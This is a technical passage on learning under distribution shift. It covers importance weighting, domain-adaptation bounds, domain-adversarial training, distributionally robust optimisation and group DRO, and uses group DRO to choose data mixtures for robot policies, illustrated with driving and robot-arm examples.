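Under covariate shift, p(y | x) stays the same, and the source labels are still correct. The source merely has the wrong proportions of each kind of input. Importance weighting corrects them by giving each source example the weight w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x), the ratio of its density in the target to its density in the source. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (2021) states the identity behind the method:

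E_T( ℓ(f(x), y) ) = E_S( w(x) ℓ(f(x), y) ).

Suppose 90% of the source images show streets by day and 10% at night, while the target images are 30% day and 70% night. Each daytime image then has a weight of 0.3/0.9, or one third, and each night image has a weight of 0.7/0.1, or 7.

| Model | Loss by day | Loss at night | Source average | Weighted source average | Target average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
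| A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

ERM selects model A because night images are rare in the source. Weighted training selects model B, which is better for the target. DRO might also have raised the weight of the night images, but by an amount that depended on the chosen radius, whereas in weighted training the target images determine the amount.

Large weights make the estimate noisy. With 1,000 source images, the 100 night images carry 70% of the total weight, and the weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average over 200 images. If only 10 of the 1,000 showed night streets, each would have a weight of 70, and the average would be about as noisy as one over 20 images. One mislabelled night image would then carry 7% of the total weight. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that a few examples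 can dominate training in this way, and that finite-sample guarantees need the average squared weight to be finite, a condition that often fails in practice. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, prove guarantees under that condition and point out simple cases in which weighting fails.

*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes one remedy, raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1. This reduces the noise but moves the result back towards the source. With a power of one half, the weights in the example become 0.58 and 2.65, and models A and B come out almost equal.

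### Target inputs with no source counterpart

Suppose instead that the source has no night images. The weighted average covers only source images, so it leaves out night images entirely. Every daytime image gets the same weight, 0.3, so weighted training chooses model A, as ERM does. Model A's weighted loss is 0.03, but its true loss on the target is 0.31.

*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the weighted loss equals the target loss for every classifier if everything that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. It also proves that otherwise the weighted loss is lower than the target loss for every classifier, provided the loss is always positive, as cross-entropy is. KL ambiguity sets also fail to cover cases that cannot occur in the source.

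A model may be right about the missing inputs by luck. In a toy problem from Fang and colleagues, points of two colours fill four squares, and the training data cover only the two squares on the left. Weighting worked well in one version of the problem and failed completely in another. They propose identifying the target examples that lie outside the training data and training directly on them, which requires labels. For the truck that carries traffic lights, somebody would already need to have photographed such a truck and recorded the right response. Fang and colleagues also note that existing tests for distribution shift are not good at distinguishing new kinds of input from changes in the frequency of familiar ones.

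### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a bound that does not require the target to lie inside the source. It concerns classifiers with two possible answers. Let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the shares of source and target inputs that a classifier h gets wrong. Then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ,

plus a sampling term that shrinks as the unlabelled data grow.

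The distance d compares the domains using the class of classifiers the engineer will consider. Any two classifiers in the class disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs, and ½ d is the largest difference between those two shares over all pairs. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the class can reach.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that reaches λ. On a target input, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree. They disagree on the target at a rate at most ½ d higher than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these rates gives the bound.

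Suppose a drone's classifier separates "obstacle" from "free path" with a 5% error rate by day. Suppose also that the rate at which any two classifiers in its class disagree changes by at most 12 percentage points between day and night, and that one classifier in the class has an error rate of 1% by day and 3% at night. The drone's error rate at night is then at most 5 + 12 + (1 + 3) = 21%. If better features cut the 12 points to 2 and nothing else changed, the limit would fall to 11%.

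An engineer can measure the source error and use unlabelled images to estimate the distance, but cannot measure λ without target labels. The sampling term is also large for rich classes of model. With a VC dimension (a standard measure of richness) of 1,000 and 100,000 unlabelled images from each domain, it exceeds 1, the highest possible error rate. The bound is a useful guide to what adaptation has to achieve, but an engineer could not use it to certify a drone's detector.

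*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that a better algorithm cannot remove the need for these conditions. In one example, source and target points alternate along a line. Every source point belongs to class 0 and every target point to class 1. No point occurs in both domains, so covariate shift holds trivially, and the distance is tiny. Yet a classifier that fits the source is wrong about nearly the whole target. The paper proves that, without target labels, covariate shift combined with only a small distance or only a small λ is not enough to guarantee success. Reweighting can greatly improve the result on one task and badly damage it on another that looks identical in the available data.

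### Domain-adversarial training

Since most methods cannot control λ, they try to reduce the distance by looking for features in which the source and the target are alike. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) train three networks together. A feature extractor turns each image into features, a label predictor uses the features to predict the image's class, and a discriminator uses them to predict whether the image is from the source or the target. The label predictor is trained on labelled source images. The discriminator is trained on images from both domains, since the engineer always knows which domain an image came from.

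Training adjusts the feature extractor to lower the label predictor's loss and raise the discriminator's. A gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the discriminator makes this possible with ordinary backpropagation. It passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by a negative number on the backward pass.

The discriminator's error rate e also gives an estimate of the distance, 2(1 − 2e). The estimate is 1.6 at an error rate of 10%, 0.2 at 45%, and zero at 50%, when the discriminator does no better than chance. This estimate only approximates the d in the bound, which is based on disagreements between pairs of classifiers. *Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Object Detection in the Wild* (2018) applies the same mechanism to an object detector. Other methods translate images into the style of the other domain.

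The gain from domain adaptation depends on having enough target data. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports an example with handwritten digits. A classifier trained on digits from postal envelopes recognised 60.4% of MNIST digits without adaptation. Domain-adversarial training raised this to 74.8% with 100 unlabelled target images per class, but lowered it to 51.1% with 10.

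### When alignment pairs the wrong classes

Even with plenty of data, alignment can raise λ while it lowers the distance. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) give a one-dimensional example in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and belong to class 1 above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and belong to class 1 below 1½. A classifier that predicts class 1 between −½ and 1½ makes no mistakes in either domain.

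Now suppose the feature extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains then fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, and no discriminator can separate them. But class 1 is the upper half of the interval in the source and the lower half in the target. Any classifier therefore classifies each point correctly in exactly one domain, so its two error rates add up to 100%. A classifier that makes no errors on the source misclassifies every target input. The bound still holds because λ has risen from 0 to 1.

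When the classes have different frequencies in the two domains, perfect alignment forces some error. Zhao and colleagues prove that the source error and the target error add up to at least

½ (D_Y − D_Z)².

D_Y is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the class frequencies in the two domains, and D_Z is the same distance between the feature distributions. This distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. The result applies when D_Y is at least as large as D_Z, and the minimum error is highest when alignment has reduced D_Z to zero.

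The pedestrian detector moves from a country where 1 image patch in 100 shows a pedestrian to one where 1 in 10 does. If its features have the same distribution in both countries, it must report pedestrians equally often in both. A detector that is perfect at home then reports them in 1% of patches abroad, so it misses at least nine pedestrians in ten. The theorem implies that the error rates in the two countries sum to at least 1.6%, but this calculation shows that they sum to at least 9%. A detector that never reported a pedestrian would have error rates summing to 11%.

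Zhao and colleagues observed a similar effect on three collections of digits whose class frequencies differ. Target accuracy rose rapidly for fewer than ten iterations of domain-adversarial training, then gradually fell while source accuracy kept improving. An engineer without target labels could not see this peak and would not know when to stop training. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) similarly argues that features which discard information to align the domains may introduce an error that nobody can observe.

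### One anomalous frame in a thousand

Suppose the target is ordinary driving, except that one frame in a thousand shows the truck with its traffic lights. At ten frames a second, that is 3.6 seconds in an hour. A thousandth of the probability has moved, so the total variation between source and target is at most 0.001. The term ½ d in Ben-David and colleagues' bound cannot exceed the total variation, so the truck raises that term by at most 0.1 percentage points.

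Given equal numbers of frames from each domain, even the best possible discriminator would misclassify at least 49.95% of them. In a test on 20,000 frames, chance alone typically moves the measured error rate by about 0.35 percentage points, seven times the truck's contribution. The gradient that reaches the feature extractor therefore contains almost no information about the truck.

This calculation ignores how serious each mistake is. Suppose ordinary mistakes occur in 5% of frames and have a loss of 1, while mistakes about the truck occur in 0.1% of frames and have a loss of 10,000. Mistakes about the truck then add 10 to the average loss per frame, compared with 0.05 from ordinary mistakes, but they raise the error rate only from 5% to about 5.1%. Multiplying the distance by the highest possible loss would correct the bound, but it would not give the discriminator any more to learn from.

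A stronger signal might even do harm. To make frames of the truck indistinguishable from source frames, the extractor would have to give the truck the features of something in the source data. The closest match is probably a working traffic light, for which the label predictor has learned to predict "stop". If a runtime monitor used the same features, alignment could also remove the differences it needs to recognise the frame as unusual.

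Anomalies can also be common and still leave the distance at zero, if they look familiar to the model. Suppose that 10% of source frames contain a traffic light, always a working one. The car now drives in a depot yard, where 10% of frames contain a light and every light is on the back of a truck. If the features record only that a light is present, the two domains are already identical. The source error and the distance are both zero, but the target error is 10%, because the model stops for every light. The joint error λ is also 10%, since no model that uses these features can be right in both places. Features that recorded the truck as well could bring λ down, but they would let the discriminator separate the domains, so domain-adversarial training works against them. (Methods that allow for unknown classes in the target come in a later section.)

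### Ambiguity sets around the target

Target samples are often small, a weakness of adaptation that DRO can compensate for. Awad and Atia (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Domain Adaptation*, weight the source examples to resemble the target, then train for the worst case among distributions within a chosen radius of the weighted data. They measure distance by the maximum mean discrepancy, the largest difference between two distributions in the average value of any function from a chosen family. They prove that if covariate shift holds and no weight exceeds a limit B, their formula for the radius makes the set contain the target distribution with high probability. With B = 7, as in the day and night example, and 10,000 examples from each domain, the radius for 95% probability is about 0.28, where the maximum possible distance is about 1.41. More data from both domains would shrink the radius.

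In a synthetic regression test with noisy inputs, the method had an average loss of 0.556, compared with 1.540 for DRO around the unweighted source. The theorem does not strictly cover this test, because the source and target inputs follow two normal distributions whose density ratio is unbounded.

The method in *Distributionally Robust Domain Adaptation via Optimal Transport* (Awad, Aeron and Atia, 2024) does not require the domains to overlap. It moves the source inputs close to the target inputs at the lowest total transport cost, keeps the source labels, and places a Wasserstein ball around the result. In a simulation with 50 examples from each domain, the worst-case loss over this ball reliably exceeded the target loss at a much smaller radius than for a ball around the source. The method assumes that the labels are still correct after the lowest-cost transport. In Zhao and colleagues'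 one-dimensional example, that transport would move every source point 2 units to the right and make every label wrong.

Kim and colleagues allow for uncertainty about the labels too. They first fit several label models, each estimating p(y | x) from a different source domain. Their ambiguity set contains distributions whose inputs are close to the target inputs in feature space and whose labels follow some mixture of the label models. At each training step, the adversary moves the target images' features in the direction that raises the loss and gives more weight to the label models on which the current classifier has the highest loss. The classifier then trains on the moved features, using the mixture's probabilities as labels.

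Kim and colleagues designed the method for several sources but tested it with one source at a time, treating ten random subsamples of that source as separate domains. When they adapted from photographs of house numbers to MNIST with only ten unlabelled images per digit, the method reached 87.0% accuracy, compared with 61.2% for domain-adversarial training.

In their other tests, an irrelevant feature misleads the model. The source photographs in Waterbirds show landbirds on land and on water, but waterbirds only on water, and the target consists of waterbirds on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair. All the blond people in the source are women, and the target consists of blond men. In Coloured MNIST, every green digit in the source is a 1, and the target consists of green 0s.

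| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the source | 48.4% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 35.8% | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| Ambiguity set around the target, tuned with labelled target images | 87.3% | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| Ambiguity set around the target, tuned without them | 83.3% | 76.0% | 4.9% |
| Group DRO with labelled target images in training | 90.6% | 89.3% | 73.1% |

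Domain-adversarial training did worse than ERM on the first two, which fits the theorem about class frequencies. The source has two classes and the target only one, so a classifier with aligned features predicts the target's class too rarely. The single class also makes the high scores less impressive, because a classifier that always answered "waterbird" would score 100%. Tuning with ten labelled target images favours such a classifier, though most of the gain remains without them.

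The method fails almost completely on Coloured MNIST. Colour is such an easy cue that all ten label models probably learned that green means 1, and if so, no mixture of them contains the right answer. The same would happen with the truck. Label models trained on streets where every traffic light worked would all predict "stop", and so would every mixture the adversary could choose.

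## Robust training over groups of data

Group DRO trains a model on labelled data sorted into groups, concentrating on whichever group the model performs worst on. It needs no data from the target domain. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into an algorithm for large neural networks. Roboticists later adapted it to decide how much of each dataset a robot arm should learn from.

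### The algorithm

The adversary does the most damage by putting all the weight on the worst of the m groups, so training amounts to minimising the highest average loss of any group. One way to do this is to find the worst group at each step and train on it alone, but Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable. Their own algorithm gives each group g a weight q_g, which starts at 1/m, and repeats four steps:

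1. Pick a group g at random and draw a training example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss ℓ on that example.
3. Multiply q_g by exp(ηℓ), where η is a small step size, then divide all the weights by their sum so that they again add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to lower ℓ, with a step whose length is proportional to q_g.

The third step is called exponentiated gradient ascent. The adversary adjusts the weights to raise the weighted sum of the group losses. The slope of that sum with respect to q_g is the loss of group g, so the group with the highest loss gains weight fastest.

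Suppose a classifier has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5 on four groups, each weighted 25%. To simplify the arithmetic, let η be 1 and update all four weights at once. The new weights are 13%, 13%, 20% and 54%. If the losses stayed the same, another update would raise the last weight to 80%. But the model now learns mostly from the fourth group, so that group's loss falls and its weight grows more slowly. Real step sizes are far smaller, and the weights follow the losses over many steps.

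The extra work adds less than 5% to the time for each pass through the training data. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the gap between the worst-group loss and its best possible value shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. For neural networks, the evidence comes from experiments.

### Waterbirds

The best-known experiment uses Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a model can do well on average by relying on the background. Bird type and background define four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group.

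With standard settings, ERM classified 97.3% of test images correctly but only 60.0% of the worst group. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9%. On the CelebA portraits, where the smallest group is blond men, both methods reached only 41.1% on the worst group. The networks classified nearly every training image of a blond man correctly but misclassified most new ones. A large network can memorise its training images, and once the loss is close to zero in every group, group DRO has no high-loss group to give more weight.

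Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped the networks from memorising by strongly penalising large parameters or by ending training early. They also added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant chosen by validation. This term gives more weight in training to small groups, for which training loss is a poor guide to test loss. When used with the strong penalty, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

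| Settings on Waterbirds | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Best settings for each method | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |

The second and third rows make group DRO look better than it is, because those settings are very bad for ERM. The last row is the fair comparison, and there group DRO gains about 28 percentage points on the worst group and loses 3.5 on average.

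Much of that gain is possible without an adversary. When Sagawa and colleagues gave each group a fixed weight inversely proportional to its size, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds reached 88.0%. But fixed weights don't account for how hard a group is. On a language task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, worst-group accuracy was 64.8% with fixed weights, 66.4% with ERM and 77.7% with group DRO.

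### Training without group labels

Datasets often lack labels for which group each example belongs to. The CVaR form of DRO, which trains on the fraction α of examples with the highest loss, seems able to protect every group without these labels. If every group makes up at least a fraction α of the data, no group can have a higher average loss than these examples, so a low CVaR guarantees a low average loss in every group.

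Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, trained networks with CVaR and with chi-squared DRO on COMPAS, a real dataset of criminal records used to predict reoffending. For most of the training run, both methods were less accurate than ERM, on average and on the worst group, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply from one pass through the data to the next. Their training loss fell smoothly throughout, so the optimiser was working properly.

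Zhai and colleagues suspected that the DRO methods were unstable because of outliers, examples with wrong labels or other features that a model should not fit. They removed the 1,000 of 5,049 training examples with the highest loss under ERM, and both DRO methods became stable and accurate. They then flipped a fifth of the remaining labels at random. This barely affected ERM, but the DRO methods, which give the most weight to the examples with the highest losses, became erratic again.

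Their remedy, DORO, drops the small fraction ε of examples with the highest losses in each batch, then applies DRO to the rest. On CelebA, CVaR had raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 53.9% to 66.4% but lowered average accuracy from 95.0% to 82.8%. With DORO, worst-group accuracy was 72.2% and average accuracy was 92.9%. Worst-group accuracy still varied widely between passes, with a standard deviation of 17 points, compared with 21 for plain CVaR and 9 for ERM. Zhai and colleagues used validation data with group labels to choose which version of the network to keep, and they report that choosing without such labels is very hard.

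The best value of α on CelebA with DORO was about 0.25, but the smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data, so the guarantee does not cover it. The filter is also a problem for semantic anomalies. If a driving dataset included one correctly labelled scene of the truck with its traffic lights, an ordinary model would probably have a very high loss on it. DORO would discard the scene as readily as a labelling error, because it filters by loss alone.

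### How group DRO compares with its rivals now

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared specialised methods with simple data balancing, which discards or reweights examples until the classes or groups are equal in size. Balancing matched the best methods and trained faster. They also concluded that group labels matter more for choosing between trained models than for training them.

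In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) kept a network's features fixed and retrained only its last layer in several ways. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 51.0% with ERM, 63.2% with balanced subsampling and 65.4% with group DRO. On CelebA, it was 41.6%, 75.3% and 75.7% respectively. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which fits the last layer to data with equal numbers from each group, outperformed all three, reaching 81.2% on Waterbirds and 85.1% on CelebA. In earlier published work, group DRO applied to a whole network reaches about 91% on Waterbirds, so restricting it to the last layer lowers its accuracy considerably.

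Without group labels, the comparison with ERM goes either way. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, ran CVaR-based DRO on seven datasets and chose its settings without group labels:

| Dataset | ERM, worst group | CVaR-based DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 75.5% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 60.2% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 41.7% | 50.2% |
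| CivilComments (online comments) | 63.2% | 62.9% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 66.4% | 48.2% |
| GRACE (heart patients) | 93.3% | 88.7% |
| MIMIC-IV (intensive-care records) | 72.1% | 38.3% |

On MIMIC-IV, using group labels only in the validation data raised the DRO figure from 38.3% to 76.2%, slightly above ERM. This fits Idrissi and colleagues' finding that group labels matter most for choosing a model.

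When labels are available for training as well, group DRO usually has higher worst-group accuracy than ERM but lower average accuracy. On one dataset in *Change is Hard* (2023), a benchmark of shifts between subpopulations, worst-group accuracy rose from 50.2% to 74.5% while average accuracy fell from 86.9% to 78.9%. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO generally corrected biased models better than DFR, though it took longer to converge and in one test reduced accuracy on the majority groups. The gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and DRO remains with large pretrained models. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), fine-tuning tabular models with ERM gave an average worst-group accuracy of 48.0%, compared with 69.0% with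 DRO.

Improving accuracy on the worst group does not make the model's stated uncertainty reliable for that group. Octadion and colleagues had classifiers output a set of possible labels, calibrated to include the correct one 90% of the time. In one setting, the sets included the correct label for 89% of all test images but only 51% of images of waterbirds on land. Using a separate threshold for each group, with no retraining, raised the worst group's rate by up to 34.5 percentage points. Once these thresholds were in place, the choice of training method had a much smaller effect. Separate thresholds would benefit a robot that asks for help when its set contains several labels, provided that someone had defined the right groups.

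### Re-Mix and the choice of robot data

In robotics, the groups are often whole datasets. The Open X-Embodiment collection pools more than 60 datasets containing over two million recorded movements of different robots in different laboratories. The developers of the RT-X models, general-purpose policies released with the collection, chose 12 of these datasets and set their proportions by expert judgement. *Re-Mix* (Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues, 2024) uses group DRO to set the proportions automatically.

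Applying group DRO directly to the behaviour-cloning loss can give too much weight to datasets whose loss stays high however well the policy has learned them. This loss, −log π(a | s), is high when the policy π gives a low probability to the demonstrator's action a in state s, and the adversary gives the most weight to the dataset with the highest loss. Unscrewing a bottle cap involves complicated rotations that demonstrators perform in several ways, so its loss may always exceed that of picking up a block. Careless demonstrations also keep a dataset's loss high.

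Re-Mix instead uses the excess loss. It first trains a reference policy π_ref in the ordinary way on all the data, then solves

min over π of max over α of Σ αᵢ ( Lᵢ(π) − Lᵢ(π_ref) ),

where Lᵢ is the average loss on dataset i and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. A dataset that is easy has a low loss under both policies, and one that is impossible to fit has a high loss under both, so neither attracts much weight. Weight goes to datasets on which the new policy still lags behind the reference.

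Robot data required three further changes:

- **Normalised actions.** One dataset may record movements in inches and another in metres, or contain much faster movements, and larger numbers produce larger losses. Re-Mix rescales the actions of each dataset separately to mean 0 and variance 1. Hejna and colleagues tested this on real demonstrations mixed with a second set whose actions were random noise. When they merely squeezed the real actions into the range from −1 to 1, group DRO gave 94.3% of the weight to the noise. With the proper rescaling it gave the noise 15.8%.
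- **Discretised actions.** Re-Mix divides each dimension of an action into bins, and the policy predicts a probability for each bin. With a squared-error loss, a freak action ten times further off counts a hundred times as much, and a few of these can make a dataset look as though it still has much to teach. Bins also let a policy represent two good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, can represent both options too, but their training provides only an upper bound on the true loss, and computing it is expensive.
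- **Early stopping.** Some of the datasets have only about 100 demonstrations. If the reference policy memorises them, its loss there falls to almost zero, and the excess loss becomes the plain loss again. Re-Mix therefore uses the last saved version of the reference before it starts to overfit any dataset, judged by held-out demonstrations.

After robust training, Re-Mix discards the policy and keeps only the group weights, averaged over the run. It then trains an ordinary diffusion policy on data mixed in those proportions. Hejna and colleagues separate the two stages because models trained directly by robust optimisation often perform worse overall. The robot therefore runs a policy trained by weighted ERM, without DRO's worst-case guarantee.

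### Trials on two robot arms

Hejna and colleagues had no access to the robots used to collect the data, so they built their own setups with two common arms, a WidowX and a Franka. They trained policies on 350,000 demonstrations from 11 of the datasets behind the RT-X models. Policies trained on these data alone failed in the new setups, regardless of how the datasets were mixed.

Hejna and colleagues had to add demonstrations from the new setup to get any successes to compare. They added 25 for each of three representative tasks, such as moving a cup into a sink, and these made up 5% of the final training mixture. The results that follow therefore show which mixture best prepares a policy that has also seen labelled examples from its new surroundings. They are not evidence that any mixture lets a robot work unaided in a new place, even an ordinary one like those tested.

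The test tasks differed somewhat from the added demonstrations. For instance, the WidowX arm had to pick up an unfamiliar carrot or a fork in a new position. The Franka arm had the same tasks as in its added demonstrations, putting a pen in a cup and flipping a bowl, but with a different pen and new starting positions. Each policy had 10 trials per task, and the averages for the RT-X data cover two tasks on each arm, or 40 trials.

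The Re-Mix proportions beat uniform sampling, in which every recorded step has the same chance of selection, by 38 points, and the experts' proportions by 32. Hejna and colleagues then cut the data to a quarter, removing more from the datasets with low weights. Success was 82.5% with Re-Mix, 52.5% with the experts' weights and 37.5% with uniform sampling. With 40 trials each, the first two figures have standard errors of about 6 and 8 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between them. The order of the three methods is clearer than the size of the gaps, because the reported figures don't quite fit together. Re-Mix reportedly lost 2.5 points from the cut and the experts' mixture more than 10. If the experts' mixture started 32 points behind, it should have ended near 43%, not at 52.5%.

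On Bridge V2, a dataset of WidowX demonstrations from many scenes, Re-Mix made no notable difference when the policy trained on all the data. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the policy could fit every scene well, so the proportions hardly mattered. With a quarter of the data, Re-Mix again performed better.

Re-Mix halved the weight of the Kuka dataset, from 24.9% to 12.1%. A robot had collected those data by itself, and many of its movements were poor. Re-Mix also raised the weight of Toto, a small dataset, from 3.4% to 16.3%. Hejna and colleagues think this happened because Toto's actions have an odd distribution that remains hard to fit after rescaling, and they list the tendency to favour such datasets as a limitation. Part of Re-Mix's gain may have been luck, because Toto also contains pouring motions that resemble flipping a bowl, one of the tasks on which Re-Mix did particularly well.

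A simulated test gives cleaner evidence that the method can identify good data. The training set had 300 demonstrations by six people, two labelled as better operators and two as worse. Re-Mix did not use those labels, yet it raised the better pair's share from 23% to 43%. With half the data, the resulting policy succeeded in 77 of 100 trials, compared with 53 for uniform sampling.

Separate tests also showed that two of the changes for robot data were necessary. Taking the reference policy from 50,000 steps after the right stopping point lowered success by more than 15% on average, and computing the weights with continuous actions worked significantly worse than with binned ones.

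### ProMix

Re-Mix must train two policies on the full data before the final one. In *ProMix*, Sima, Xue and Guo (2026) do the search with small networks of 15 million trainable parameters and reuse the resulting data weights for models of up to 7 billion. The search takes 11 hours on one graphics processor, 3 for the reference policy and 8 for the small policy, which they call the proxy. By their accounting, the search would take 192 hours with full-size policies for a 7-billion-parameter model.

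The paper gives a small example of why the reference matters. Dataset A is so noisy that no policy can have a loss below 0.90, which both the reference and the proxy have reached. On dataset B, the reference has a loss of 0.50 and the proxy 0.60, but a loss of 0.20 is possible. Plain group DRO compares the proxy's losses, 0.90 and 0.60, and puts all the weight on A, where the proxy cannot improve. Using the excess loss, which is the proxy's loss minus the reference's, puts all the weight on B, because the excess is 0 for A and 0.10 for B. However, once the proxy reaches 0.50 on B, its excess loss there is also zero, although it could still cut its loss by more than half. The excess loss therefore cannot distinguish a dataset on which the reference has learned nothing from one that is pure noise.

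Putting all the weight on one dataset is risky in either case, so ProMix adds a reward for spreading it. Each dataset's optimal weight is then proportional to exp(excess/λ). With the paper's setting of λ = 0.1, B would get 73% of the weight in the example and A would get 27%.

Sima and colleagues tested the method on 9,500 episodes from the Open X-Embodiment collection, divided into seven domains, each a type of task on a particular robot. They ran the policies on the corresponding physical robots, with 20 trials for each of 15 held-out tasks. The table shows success rates for policies with 50 million parameters.

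| Mixture | Average | Worst of the seven domains |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 64.1% | 47.2% |
| Equal share for each domain | 68.4% | 51.4% |
| Expert weights | 70.3% | 54.6% |
| Re-Mix, reimplemented | 74.8% | 65.4% |
| ProMix | 76.2% | 68.5% |
| ProMix without the reference | 72.4% | 54.2% |
| ProMix without the reward for spreading | 73.8% | 48.7% |

The difference between ProMix and Re-Mix is within the noise, as Sima and colleagues acknowledge, so the advantage of ProMix is that it needs less compute. Both parts of its objective matter most for the worst domain. Without the reward for spreading weight across domains, nearly all the weight went to one domain, and the worst domain did worse than with equal weights.

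Peg insertion had the lowest score with equal shares, but ProMix raised it from 51.4% to 72.3%. With ProMix, the lowest score was for either table wiping or mug handling, the two domains for which the paper gives no separate figures. If the averages are plain means over the seven domains, as the paper describes, those two together averaged about 80% with equal shares and about 75% with ProMix. ProMix seems to have achieved some of its gains elsewhere by doing worse on these two.

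### What the groups contain

In Waterbirds, a group is a combination of a bird type and a background. On the Bridge data, Hejna and colleagues used 32 scenes as groups, including toy kitchens, sinks and a laundry machine. On the RT-X data, each group was a dataset from a particular source. In ProMix, each group paired a robot with a task. All of these groups are large, familiar categories that someone could name in advance, and they describe where the data came from. None of them is made up of situations in which a familiar object calls for an unusual response.

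A rare event in such a group can barely affect training, because group DRO uses the group's average loss. Suppose a group of 1,000 motorway scenes includes one with the truck and its traffic lights. If the loss is 5 on that scene and 0.1 on each of the others, the average is about 0.105 instead of 0.1, so the truck has almost no influence on the weights.

Splitting the data more finely does not solve this. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) found that overly small groups fragment the training signal, and that it matters whether the groups are meaningful. In one of its tests on microscope images, group DRO scored 52.5% with images grouped by cell type and 42.3% with images grouped by sample plate. A group for the truck would be small and meaningful, but someone would have to think of creating it.

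The data within a group can change even when the group is well chosen. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species among the minority birds in Waterbirds but kept the same four groups. Worst-group accuracy fell considerably for most of the methods it compared.

### Groups that nobody defined

Suppose two models both have a loss of 0.3 on every known group. On another group, which makes up 5% of the training data but which nobody has labelled as a group, the first has a loss of 0.4 and the second a loss of 3. The models tie under group DRO over the known groups, but the first is better under ERM because its average loss is 0.305, compared with 0.435 for the second. Leaving a group out can therefore make group DRO a worse choice than ordinary training. Gourabathina and colleagues prove more generally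 that, for any division of the data, there is some group whose omission either leaves ERM as one of the best solutions to the group DRO problem or allows a solution that does worse than ERM on the omitted group. The theorem does not imply that every omitted group fares worse this way.

In practice, group DRO sometimes also improves results on groups it was not given. When Gourabathina and colleagues gave it only the patients' race in the chest X-ray data, it reached 69.6% on the worst combination of race and gender, against 41.7% for ERM. Those combinations overlap with the known groups, and the training data contained every combination.

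Other tests had less encouraging results. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) used images with two misleading features and provided labels for only one. Models trained with the labels relied less on that feature, but not necessarily less on the other. In *ExMap* (2024), the task was to classify cars that usually appeared with a typical background and a typical nearby object. Retraining the model to rely less on one of these cues made it rely more on the other.

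Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains how this can hurt one group, using a simple linear model that adds up a vote from each feature. Suppose the car has a strength of 1, the background 1.5 and the nearby object 1. When the background is misleading and the object is helpful, the votes total 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the model is right. If training removes the model's reliance on the object, the total drops to −0.5, and the model is wrong. Alavi proves that the worst accuracy over all combinations of cues never falls as training neutralises more of them, but accuracy on a single combination can fall, as it does in this example. Alavi analyses training on edited images, not group DRO, but a group DRO model that stops using one cue could lose accidental help in the same way.

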